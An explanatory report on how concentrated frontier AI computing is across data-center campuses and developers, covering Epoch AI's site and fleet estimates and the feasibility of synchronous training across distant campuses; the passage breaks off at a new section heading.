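# What could spread frontier AI computing beyond a few large campuses

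## What does it mean that frontier AI compute is concentrated, and why did it become so?

Companies train and run modern AI systems on specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings with the electricity and cooling that densely packed computers need. The industry calls the capacity of these chips "compute". Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, on about 25,000 chips. The largest sites now hold several hundred thousand newer, faster chips. Most of these sites are in the United States, and a handful of technology companies own them. Most of the public figures come from Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of these sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, so a flaw in its methods would affect much of what outsiders know about the subject.

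### How a training run uses chips

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Training is the computation that sets them, and a *frontier training run* produces one of the most capable models of its time. Its first and most tightly coupled stage is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data. The chips process the data in batches. For each batch, they compute the model's predictions, measure the error, and calculate the *gradient*, the direction in which the parameters should change to reduce that error. The training software then adjusts the parameters and repeats the process with the next batch, many thousands of times. This takes so much arithmetic that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to train Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025.

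The simplest way to share out this work is *data parallelism*. Each group of chips holds a copy of the model and takes its own part of the batch. The groups then combine their gradients, so that every copy makes the same adjustment and all of them stay identical. More copies mean a shorter run. Lockwood (2026), in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, gives the sum: a run that takes a month on 10,000 chips takes about three days on 100,000. (Lockwood used to work on Microsoft's largest training clusters, and comes back below as a skeptic about them.)

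A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers also divide each copy. They put different layers on different chips and split individual multiplications within a layer across several chips. These chips must pass intermediate results to one another throughout every step. In *synchronous training*, all chips must exchange results before any can take the next step, so one slow link or failed chip can hold up the rest.

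*Inference* is running a trained model to produce outputs, such as an answer to a user's question. It needs far fewer chips at a time than training does. Lockwood reckons that OpenAI designed its mainstream model of 2024 to answer a request on a single server of eight chips. Inference still uses a lot of compute in total because there are so many requests. Roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and the rest to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

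A site's size can be measured by its IT power or in H100-equivalents. *IT power* is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling and other overhead. The whole facility typically needs 1.2 to 1.4 times as much. An *H100-equivalent* (H100e) is the computing capacity equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates a site's H100e by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations, then dividing by the H100's rate, 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second. A million of Google's TPU v7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100e. These figures use theoretical peak speeds, and a chip's actual speed depends on the job.

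A *campus* is one or more data-center buildings on the same site or within about 10 km of each other, counted as one location. Epoch AI uses this distance as a rule of thumb, and it affects the count. Google's sites at Council Bluffs, Omaha and Papillion, on the border of Iowa and Nebraska, are about 15 miles (24 km) apart, according to the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. They count as three campuses under this rule, even though Google has been connecting its sites in that region with high-bandwidth fiber.

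### Three meanings of concentration

Concentration can also refer to where a single training run takes place. A run is concentrated in this sense if all its chips are on one campus. The size of the campus then limits the size of the run, but runs are often well below that limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that Meta built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 but trained Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run it disclosed in 2025, on 32,000. A big campus may be running a dozen unrelated jobs. A run can also use more than one cluster. Lockwood's *multicluster training* records OpenAI's confirmation that it used several for GPT-4.5, its very large model of early 2025.

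Concentration can also describe a developer's whole fleet, meaning all the chips it uses for research, training and inference, wherever they are. The final training run of a flagship model uses a modest share of those chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent most of its 2024 research and development compute on experiments and other research. A developer could therefore do all its big training runs on a single campus while most of its chips are elsewhere.

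Compute can also be concentrated by company rather than by place, when a few companies own or rent most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, are not on that list because they rent nearly all the compute they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

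A company's largest campus can grow while holding a smaller share of the company's total compute, as happened at xAI. At the end of 2024, xAI had about 203,000 H100e, of which about 167,000, or 82%, were on one campus in Memphis, Tennessee. A year later, its largest campus had grown to 278,000 H100e but held only about 45% of the fleet, because the fleet had grown faster.

Microsoft is joining its new Fairwater campuses with a private optical network so that they can work as one machine, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. A training run could then spread over several states without changing who owns the chips. The chips at Colossus 2, xAI's newer campus in Memphis, are in one place and have one owner, SpaceXAI (the name xAI took after SpaceX bought it), but Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) lists three users: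 SpaceXAI itself, the coding-tool company Cursor, and Anthropic, a direct competitor.

A forecast that "compute will spread out" is of little use unless the forecaster says which kind of spreading they mean. For a regulator who wants to inspect training runs, the number of campuses per run matters most. Someone worried about market power needs to know who the owners and tenants are, and these may stay the same even if a dozen new sites open.

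### The largest campuses in late 2026

The table gives the five largest operating campuses in the data explorer that Epoch AI maintains.

| Campus | Chip owner | Main users | IT power | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 H100e |
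| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 H100e |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 H100e |

Epoch AI has published two power figures for Colossus 2. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated November 6, lists the campus at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle, a figure that goes back at least to August. The explorer lists 1,246 MW, which is the better choice because the explorer was last updated on November 23, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 ranks first by computing capacity either way, since even the August estimate put it at 1.1 million H100e.

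All of these are estimates from outside the fence. Where analysts know the number and type of chips, they multiply. Where they don't, they count the fans and cooling units visible from above and infer how much heat the computers inside must give off. About 80% of the time, Epoch AI says, an estimate of IT power falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle that means anything from roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, a range that takes in the central estimates for both Colossus 2 and Abilene. The order of the top three could easily be wrong. That they are all somewhere near a gigawatt is much safer. (San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.)

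New Carlisle ranks second by power but third by computing capacity because of its chips. Amazon fills it with its own Trainium2 processors, and the campus provides about 790 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 at Abilene, which uses recent Nvidia chips. Any claim that one site is "the largest" needs a unit, and it also needs a date because the record for a single campus, measured in H100e, has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

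The five sites in the table add up to 4.4 GW, or 28% of the 15.7 GW of IT power at the 99 sites in the explorer. Those 99 sites held an estimated 46% of the world's AI compute as of December 3, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The rest is in places that Epoch AI has not covered, many of them probably below 100 MW and hard to spot. The picture was similar a year earlier, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimated that 13 large American sites held about 15% of the world's stock of AI chips. AI compute as a whole was never concentrated in a few campuses, so the claim has to be about frontier developers in particular, and it is true of only some of them.

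### How five developers spread their fleets

The end of 2025 is the latest date with estimates of both the sites and the fleets. The fleet figures below come from Epoch AI, and the site figures come from its documentation and its table of sites by date. The last column is the largest known campus divided by the median fleet estimate.

| Developer | Fleet, H100e (90% range) | Largest known campus, H100e | Share of fleet |
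|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | Fairwater Atlanta, 370,000, shared with Microsoft | 21% at most |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | New Albany, Ohio, 210,000 | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | New Carlisle, 470,000 | 39% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | Temple, Texas, 170,000, or Prometheus, up to 410,000 | 17–41% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | Colossus 2, 278,000 | 45% |

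SpaceXAI's compute is the most concentrated. Its two Memphis campuses, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, were almost equal in size and together held about 554,000 H100e, nine-tenths of the compute it used. This is also the most reliable of the figures, because SpaceX had to describe both sites in its stock-market listing documents.

Anthropic comes next, with about 39% of its fleet at New Carlisle on the median estimate. The fleet's size is uncertain, so the estimated share ranges from 27% to 56%. Amazon also has a campus in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100e that Anthropic probably uses, though Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only user. If it is, the two campuses together held more than half of Anthropic's fleet.

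OpenAI was more spread out. Besides Fairwater Atlanta, it used Abilene (250,000 H100e at the time), a Microsoft site at Goodyear (210,000) and one called Project Osmium (150,000). Even if OpenAI had every chip at all four sites to itself, which is unlikely since Microsoft shares two of them, more than two-fifths of its fleet would have been elsewhere. Epoch AI makes the same point in a footnote and warns against estimating OpenAI's total from the Stargate campuses that get most of the press coverage.

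Google's AI computing is spread across many campuses, which seems to reflect its years of building data centers before the AI boom. The table of sites lists eleven Google campuses running AI chips at the end of 2025, with a total capacity of about 940,000 H100e. They range from 18,000 at Pryor to 210,000 at New Albany, and most have between 45,000 and 140,000. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, shares these sites with customers who rent capacity and with Google's search and advertising businesses. DeepMind's share of any one campus is unknown, but no plausible split would make its computing as concentrated as SpaceXAI's.

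It is hard to judge how concentrated Meta's frontier AI compute is. Its Prometheus campus was growing quickly, from 92,000 H100e in mid-October to 410,000 by mid-January, and nobody outside the company knows how its hardware is divided between the AI lab and the systems that pick posts and ads.

A frontier developer does not need to keep its fleet in one place. The two largest fleets were the most dispersed, and the smallest was the most concentrated. Company age may explain part of this difference. xAI was founded in 2023 and built its first large campus quickly, whereas Google had sites across the country to expand, and OpenAI leased capacity from several landlords.

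Since then, Anthropic's fleet has spread to more sites even as its main one, New Carlisle, grew by three-quarters, reaching 818,000 H100e by October 2026. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Lake Mariner, a campus with Google chips, grew from 59,000 to 293,000 H100e at the end of October, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. If only Colossus 1 and Lake Mariner are added to the median fleet of 2025, New Carlisle still has about 39% of the total. Anthropic's part of Colossus 2 and its other new rentals must have pushed the share below that.

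The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million H100e. Chip makers had sold about 20 million by then, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running and the five had 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running and their share was about half, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. The rest went to recommendation systems, smaller developers, models that anyone can download and run, and work on images, biology or robots. The five developers' share may well be rising, since OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled.

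### Why developers built large single sites

GPT-4 led OpenAI and Microsoft to believe that a bigger machine and a bigger model would bring another leap, and Lockwood dates the race for giant clusters from its release. That belief explains why developers wanted more chips, but not why they would put them close together.

The main technical reason is that the chips need fast links between them, and distance makes such links slower and more expensive. Engineers pack 72 Nvidia chips into a single rack so that data travels only a meter or two, even though the rack then draws over 100 kilowatts, ten times as much as one in an ordinary data center. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* calculates that a good business internet connection, at 10 gigabits per second, could carry the gradient of a model with 560 million parameters in just under a second. Llama 4 Behemoth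 has 2 trillion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its gradient would take about 53 minutes on the same connection at every training step, compared with little more than a second through the network ports of one 72-chip rack.

Private fiber is far faster than an office internet line, but the comparison still shows which chips need to be close together. Chips that share one copy of the model exchange data throughout each training step, so they have to be near each other. Separate copies only need to combine gradients once per step. Physical limits therefore require tight groups of chips, but they don't determine how many of those groups must be on the same campus.

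Reliability is another reason to keep training on one campus. Each added long-distance link can fail, and spreading a run over several sites makes it harder to schedule the work, keep the sites in step and save the state of the model so that training can resume after a crash. Failures are common even at a single site. Lockwood describes frontier runs on chips that were among the first off the production line, with new network cards, new software and error messages that no one had seen before. Automation can't resolve faults that nobody has documented, so teams of specialists watched the machines day and night while the company paid for the chips whether or not they were working.

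Construction also favors a single campus, which needs only one set of local approvals and one workforce. At Abilene, about 3,000 people were working on site in July 2025. Epoch AI suggests that repeating the approvals and hiring might alone make five 1 GW campuses cost more than one 5 GW campus. Fiber across state lines also needs its own permits. The advantage of a single campus is limited, however, because one grid connection of several gigawatts is much harder to get than a small one.

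A single campus also gives developers more choice in how they train. It can run any method that works across distant sites, as well as methods that need heavy communication between all the chips, which may not work across sites. A company that spends tens of billions of dollars on a site before it knows how it will train its models in three years therefore has good reason to pay for the fast network. After weighing these points, Epoch AI expects developers to prefer single large campuses wherever they can get the power, though it considers training over many sites technically feasible.

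Lockwood thinks the case for giant clusters no longer holds. The very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025 cost 15 times as much per unit of text as its mainstream model, and OpenAI withdrew it within months. OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, was a success, and Lockwood believes OpenAI trained it on an older, smaller machine. In Lockwood's account, Microsoft and Amazon kept building huge clusters mostly because they had already spent the money.

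Lockwood's argument about timing is convincing. Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater campus in Wisconsin in mid-2023, and a site that opens in 2026 reflects what its owner believed three years earlier. The rest of his argument is weaker. He infers the size of the reasoning model's cluster from release dates and the absence of any announcement of a second big machine. He has also profiled a couple of dozen training runs and found that people now prefer runs of hours or days on moderately sized clusters, but he does not say whether any of them work at a frontier developer. He also acknowledges that larger clusters have real advantages, since a shorter run is easier on the staff and a model that is going to fail does so after hours instead of weeks. Those advantages are still a reason to build large clusters, though a more modest one than the hope of superintelligence.

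Ownership became concentrated because few companies can afford to build a campus. Epoch AI puts the capital cost at about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Utilities also worry that a young AI company might go bankrupt and leave them with new power lines and no customer, which is probably one reason OpenAI and Anthropic have historically relied on larger partners to build for them. Some companies even rent compute from competitors. Google, which probably owns more AI compute than any other company, agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 to use 110,000 chips.

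## Can one training run span several campuses, and do leading developers do this?

One training run can span several campuses, with little loss of speed according to published calculations. Google has split Gemini training runs across data centers since the first generation, and Meta trained Llama 4 across several buildings, both probably over short distances. No developer has publicly named a frontier model that it pretrained synchronously across campuses hundreds of kilometers apart, though Microsoft has built a network for that purpose.

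### How distant sites train one model

Developers would use data parallelism, as they already do inside a campus, but with each campus acting as one very large group of chips. Every campus holds at least one complete copy of the model. A training step has four parts:

1. Each campus takes a share of the batch in proportion to its computing capacity.
2. Its chips calculate gradients from that share and add them up within the campus.
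3. The campuses exchange their sums over long-distance fiber until all of them have the gradient for the whole batch.
4. Every campus makes the same adjustment to its copy of the model, and the next step begins.

The campuses can differ in size. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) gives the example of one campus with 100,000 chips and another with 75,000. The smaller one takes about three-quarters as much data so that both finish at about the same time, and the software weights their gradients accordingly.

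With more than two sites, engineers can arrange the exchange as a ring. They cut the gradient into as many pieces as there are sites, and each piece travels from site to site, with each site adding its contribution. The finished sums then travel on to the sites that still lack them. If data flows around the ring in both directions, the whole exchange takes about one circuit, and each link carries roughly one full gradient each way.

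This exchange has two costs. One is propagation delay, the time that light needs to travel through the glass, which is about 5 microseconds per kilometer. The other is transmission time, which is the amount of data divided by the bandwidth of the link:

exchange time ≈ (5 µs × km of fiber) + (bits in the gradient ÷ bits per second)

Laying more fibers reduces the transmission time but does nothing about the delay.

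Whether a given exchange time is a problem depends on how long the chips compute between exchanges. A developer could lengthen each step by using bigger batches, which give more accurate gradients, but beyond the *critical batch size* the gradient is already so accurate that adding more data to the batch hardly improves it. The number of steps the run needs is the amount of training data divided by the critical batch size, and the time available for each step is the length of the run divided by that number.

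A signal needs about 43 milliseconds to cross the United States and return. In 2024, Patel and colleagues thought this delay would be hard to overcome with ordinary synchronous training. It would be far too long for chips that exchange data thousands of times a second, but if sites exchange gradients once every five seconds, it takes up less than 1% of that time.

### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example

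Epoch AI tested the idea on an extreme case, a training run that draws 10 GW including cooling, about six times the power of Colossus 2. The run would use 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800 km ring of fiber. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. (Two pairs of these plants are about a kilometer apart or less, so the sites would count as 21 campuses under the 10 km rule.) Epoch AI uses these plants to show that enough power exists in pieces of this size, but it does not expect these particular plants to be available.

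The sites would hold about 51,000 Nvidia racks with 3.7 million chips. In 100 days, they would pretrain a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Llama 4 Behemoth was trained on just over 30 trillion.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | 2,000 trillion tokens ÷ 1.1 billion per batch | 1.8 million |
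| Time per step | 100 days ÷ 1.8 million steps | 4.75 s |
| Size of the gradient | 72 trillion parameters × 16 bits | 1.15 petabits |
| Transmission time | 1.15 petabits ÷ 6 petabits per second | 192 ms |
| Propagation delay | 4,800 km × 5 µs | 24 ms |
| Exchange time | 192 ms + 24 ms | 216 ms |
| Added training time | 216 ms ÷ 4.75 s | 4.5% |

Epoch AI rounds these to steps of about 5 seconds and exchanges of about 220 milliseconds, and concludes that the run would take at most 5% longer, or five extra days. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is pessimistic in one respect because it assumes that all the chips sit idle during the exchange. In practice, they can send the gradients of the model's last layers while still computing those of the earlier ones.

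Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million. Burying the cable costs about $53,000 per kilometer, and 120 fiber pairs with their casing add $6,700 per kilometer, bringing the ring to $290 million. The other $120 million is for about 240 switches at each site.

Epoch AI compares the network's cost with $90 billion for constructing the data centers. Its footnote assumes that 7.7 GW of the 10 GW total is available for IT, but its own overhead factor of 1.35 leaves 7.4 GW. At an average of $11.7 million per megawatt of IT power, construction would cost about $87 billion. The network would still cost only half a percent as much as construction, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

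Epoch AI's estimate for the network itself is probably too low. It omits optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back. At 800 gigabits per second each, a link of 6 petabits per second needs 7,500 of them at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. If they cost $5,000 each, which is only a guess, the total would be $1.7 billion, four times everything on Epoch AI's list. Patel and colleagues also describe amplifiers every 60 to 100 km along a long-haul route, for which Epoch AI allows less than $5 million in total. But cost is not the obstacle, because even a network ten times as expensive as estimated would add less than 2% to the combined price of the buildings and racks.

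### Where the calculation could fail

The least certain number is the batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. Epoch AI extrapolated it from research in which the critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of training data. The extrapolation extends to 2,000 trillion tokens of data, far more than any disclosed run has used. DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, used batches of at most 63 million tokens, according to its developer. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Meta's experience of training across buildings, puts the critical batch size of recent models at tens of millions of tokens.

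If the batch size limit stayed at 63 million tokens, the 10 GW run would need 32 million steps of 0.27 seconds each. A 216-millisecond exchange at each step would make the run about 80% longer, unless the chips could compute and communicate at the same time. More fiber would not fully solve this, since the propagation delay alone would take 9% of each step. The example therefore depends on batches growing with the data, which is plausible, but nobody has shown it at this scale.

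The bandwidth is also ambitious. Six petabits per second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large cable under the Atlantic. Patel and colleagues thought companies could soon reach about 5 petabits per second between campuses in the same region, but only about 1 petabit between regions. At 1 petabit per second, Epoch AI's exchange would take almost 1.2 seconds and could lengthen the run by a quarter. Patel and colleagues agree with Epoch AI that extra fibers cost little once a trench is open. The difficulty is getting permission to dig and finding the time to do it.

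According to Epoch AI, the racks at each site could send enough data to fill such a link. The smallest site it considers would have about 1,530 racks, each with network ports totaling 28.8 terabits per second. Together they could send 44 petabits per second, while the site's two long-distance links need only 12.

Epoch AI's answer on lost data is less convincing. It expects fiber errors to force about one retransmission per exchange, adding about a millisecond, and assumes that the sender repeats only the missing packet. Li and colleagues report that Meta loses packets between regions more than 20 times as often as inside a building. They also note that the usual protocol for this kind of traffic resends the lost packet and everything after it, which can be a lot of data on a long link. A developer would need a different protocol, a network that loses very few packets, or both.

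Most large models now use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. This reduces computation, but the sites still have to exchange gradients for all the parameters. In Epoch AI's example, each token uses only 4 trillion of the model's 72 trillion parameters.

Meta's researchers compared data parallelism with splitting a model by layers, which means placing different layers in different locations and passing intermediate results between them. They used two clusters joined by a link with a sixteenth of the bandwidth that the chips could use. Splitting by layers was 49% faster on a 40-billion-parameter model with 128 experts, but data parallelism was 28% faster on a 17-billion-parameter model without experts. These tests used at most 128 chips, but they suggest that data parallelism, which Epoch AI chose, may not be the best method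 for the model Epoch AI describes.

Even when sites exchange data only once per step, the way software organizes the exchange can also slow training. Li and colleagues simulated passing data around rings of 1,024 individual chips. A one-millisecond delay between buildings slowed training badly, because each chip passed on only a small piece of data and then waited. Combining the gradients within each site first avoids most of that waiting.

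Network failures can hold up a whole synchronous run and are harder to dismiss. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026) reports that several links between switches fail briefly every minute during the company's training runs. To cope, OpenAI's engineers developed a protocol that spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and drops a bad path within microseconds. This works inside a site, which has hundreds of paths, but two distant campuses may have only a handful of separate fiber routes between them. Epoch AI does not estimate how much time failures on these routes would waste.

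### Nvidia's test over 1,000 km

Nvidia has tried synchronous training over a long distance. Its engineers first trained Nemotron-4, a 340-billion-parameter model, on 3,072 chips in a Chicago data center. They then split the same number of chips equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 km away. The split system kept over 96% of the original speed. Its chips did useful work at 49% of their theoretical peak, compared with 51% at the single site.

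The software combined gradients in three stages. First, the chips inside each data center added up their gradients, leaving each chip with one slice of the total. Each slice then went to the other data center to be added to the matching slice there. Finally, the chips within each data center shared the finished slices with one another. The software also split the long-distance traffic into chunks and sent them while the chips were computing.

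A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip between the two sites. At 5 microseconds per kilometer, 1,000 km each way should take only 10 milliseconds, so the fiber must have followed a roundabout route or the equipment along it must have added delay. If the delay in Epoch AI's ring were also twice as long as expected, each exchange would take about 240 milliseconds, still only 5% of a step.

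Nvidia's test was far smaller than a frontier run. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of autumn 2026, on more than 100,000 chips, over 30 times as many as the test used. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it the company's first run of that size, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. Epoch AI's example has 1,200 times as many chips as Nvidia's test and a model with 212 times as many parameters.

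Adding chips at each site would not by itself increase the traffic between sites, because each site sends one combined gradient however many chips produced it. But unless the batch grew to match, each step would be shorter, leaving less time to exchange gradients while the chips compute. More chips would also mean more failures. Nvidia does not give the batch size or the link's bandwidth, so outsiders can't work out how the result would scale. It also sells the equipment for such networks. Still, 96% over a real 1,000 km link is good evidence that distance alone does not rule out synchronous training.

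### Where developers trained their models

The table lists what developers have said about where they trained six well-known models or model families.

| Model | Year | Developer's account | Distance between sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 2023 | Synchronous training in several data centers | Not disclosed |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | Several clusters | Not disclosed |
| Gemini 2.5 | 2025 | Synchronous training in several data centers | Not disclosed, probably neighboring buildings |
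| Llama 4 | 2025 | Over 100,000 chips in several buildings | Probably under 10 km |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Trained at Abilene | One campus for at least part of the training |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | Over 100,000 chips at the Stargate site in Texas | One campus |

Google has the longest record of training across multiple sites. Its report on the first Gemini models, reproduced in part in HackerNoon's *Gemini a family of highly capable multimodal models training infrastructure*, describes training on groups of 4,096 chips in multiple data centers. Google kept the heavy communication inside each group and used data parallelism between groups. According to the report, Google's network was fast enough for ordinary synchronous training. Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, has said the training used multiple sites and several clusters within them, which suggests that the sites were more than neighboring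 buildings.

Google also had campuses close enough together to do this. Patel and colleagues describe software called MegaScaler that Google could use to divide a synchronous run among several campuses in one region. Besides its three sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, Google was building a larger one about 50 miles away in Lincoln, Nebraska, and it had three more campuses around Columbus, Ohio. A signal covers 50 miles in about 0.4 milliseconds, so propagation delay hardly matters at such distances, and a developer can get a lot of power from several smaller sites without the difficulties of a 4,800 km ring. Google is therefore the developer most likely to have pretrained a frontier model on separate campuses, though nobody has publicly matched a particular model to particular campuses.

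Google's later report, *Gemini 2.5*, again describes synchronous data parallelism, this time between groups of 8,960 chips "distributed across multiple datacenters". That phrase can mean several buildings on one site, so it doesn't show that the run spanned several campuses. Epoch AI estimates that the run needed 2 to 20 such groups and drew 20 to 200 MW. It suspects that the groups were in two to four nearby buildings, perhaps all on the New Albany campus in Ohio. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 reports in *给 Gemini 道歉，请自觉排队* (2026) that Google released several versions of Gemini 4 that autumn, but where Google trained the model is not established.

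Meta discloses more about its network. Li and colleagues write that Meta has run synchronous jobs on about 100,000 chips in several buildings since the pretraining of Llama 4. (Epoch AI gives a figure of 32,000 chips for Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, so the 100,000 may refer to another Llama 4 run.) Meta uses data parallelism between buildings because that method tolerates slow links best, and only 11% of all traffic crosses between buildings.

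Li and colleagues do not name the buildings, but their measurements allow a rough estimate of the distance between them. 99% of messages arrived within 40 microseconds inside a building and within 85 microseconds between buildings. If travel time explains the whole difference, the buildings were about 9 km apart by fiber. Switches probably account for some of the difference, so the buildings were probably closer than that and would count as one campus under the 10 km rule. In May 2026, Meta was still aiming to train across regions more than 200 km apart.

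OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters, but this does not show that the run spanned several campuses. A cluster is a set of chips on a shared network, and two clusters can be in the same building. OpenAI's engineers have also described jobs that fill several data centers on one power grid. This suggests that the sites can be separate, but it does not show how far apart they are.

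The dispute over GPT-5.5 is about what OpenAI did at Abilene. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (April 29, 2026) states that the company trained the model there but doesn't name a stage of training. In the same month, SemiAnalysis took the view that OpenAI ran only reinforcement learning at Abilene, a later stage in which the model attempts tasks and the developer trains it on the scored results.

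The timing fits that view. On March 12, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was training a model at the first Abilene site "right now", according to *GPT 6*, an online log of news about OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5 was finished within seven weeks of that remark, so if he meant that model, its pretraining was probably over when he spoke, but this does not show where the pretraining took place. A week after its April statement, OpenAI wrote of "synchronous pretraining jobs" on its new type of network, which it had installed at Abilene and at Microsoft's Fairwater sites. It did not say which models or sites those jobs involved.

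A developer can pretrain a model on one campus, then copy the parameters to another and continue training there. The parameters need to be copied only once, so an ordinary connection is enough. Even if OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5 somewhere else, this would not make it a synchronous run, in which several campuses train the model at the same time.

Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI said it trained its newest model on one campus, its Stargate site in Texas. That site is presumably Abilene, which now has about four times the computing capacity of 100,000 of its chips but was smaller earlier in the year.

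### Microsoft's Fairwater network

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for synchronous training over long distances. Its Fairwater campuses in Atlanta and Wisconsin are about 700 miles (1,100 km) apart, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft Activates Fairwater AI Superfactory*, and a private fiber network connects them. The Atlanta campus opened in October 2025. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the campuses are so far apart because of where land and power were available. Microsoft plans to connect more campuses later.

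Microsoft added over 120,000 fiber miles across the United States in a year, according to its *Infinite scale*. If Microsoft counts each strand of glass separately, as telecommunications companies usually do, a single 700-mile cable with 170 strands would account for nearly all of that, and Epoch AI's ring would need almost six times as many fiber miles.

The network may still have more than enough bandwidth for current models. Scott Guthrie, who runs Microsoft's cloud business, said in 2025 that it could carry up to 400 terabits per second, a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's example requires. If a model with Behemoth's 2 trillion parameters were trained for 100 days on 30 trillion tokens, in batches as large as DeepSeek's, each step would last about 18 seconds. With the full 400 terabits per second available between Atlanta and Wisconsin, sending the gradient would take 80 milliseconds, and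 the network delay would add perhaps 20 more. The exchange would take well under 1% of each step. A much smaller share of the bandwidth would therefore be enough, and even a faster run would leave enough time for the exchange.

Microsoft has not named any model that it or OpenAI trained this way. When the company announced the link, Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of its Azure cloud service, said that developers would need to train across regions but that "nobody's really run into that problem yet". Traffic on the network doesn't prove that synchronous pretraining is taking place, because Microsoft also wants to use the network to move work such as reinforcement learning and producing training data to wherever chips are free. This is easier than synchronous training, and it would pay for itself even if no pretraining run ever spanned two states.

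Meanwhile, single campuses have kept growing. Fairwater Atlanta doubled in size in June 2026, when two more buildings began operating, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Epoch AI had expected companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt and to prefer networks of sites for runs of more than 10 GW. Colossus 2 and New Carlisle have already passed a gigawatt, and no disclosed run is close to 10 GW. Developers have little reason to split their largest runs across campuses as long as the largest campus can hold them.

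### The market for networks between sites

Equipment makers expect this to change. They call training across buildings and campuses "scale-across", to distinguish it from adding chips to a rack or racks to a building. As of June 2026, Marvell, which makes networking chips, planned optical links for data centers thousands of kilometers apart and intended to send samples to customers later that year (Shilov, *Marvell details vision of optically-interconnected data centers spanning across thousands of kilometers*, 2026). By November, Google and Cisco were also working on networks between regions (Shilov, *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*, 2026). Meta presented its own designs at an industry meeting in October (Sunkad and Baldonado, *OCP Summit 2026*, 2026).

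Smaller companies are buying such links too. According to DriveNets' *Scale-across AI*, the cloud provider WhiteFiber has joined two data centers 83 km apart into one cluster, though DriveNets sold WhiteFiber the network and is advertising the result. Sales of this equipment would be a poor measure of how far training has spread. Meta uses the term "scale-across" both for buildings about 10 km apart and for regions hundreds of kilometers apart, and a customer can use the same link for synchronous training, copying files or moving jobs between sites.

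## Can training spread further if the sites communicate less?

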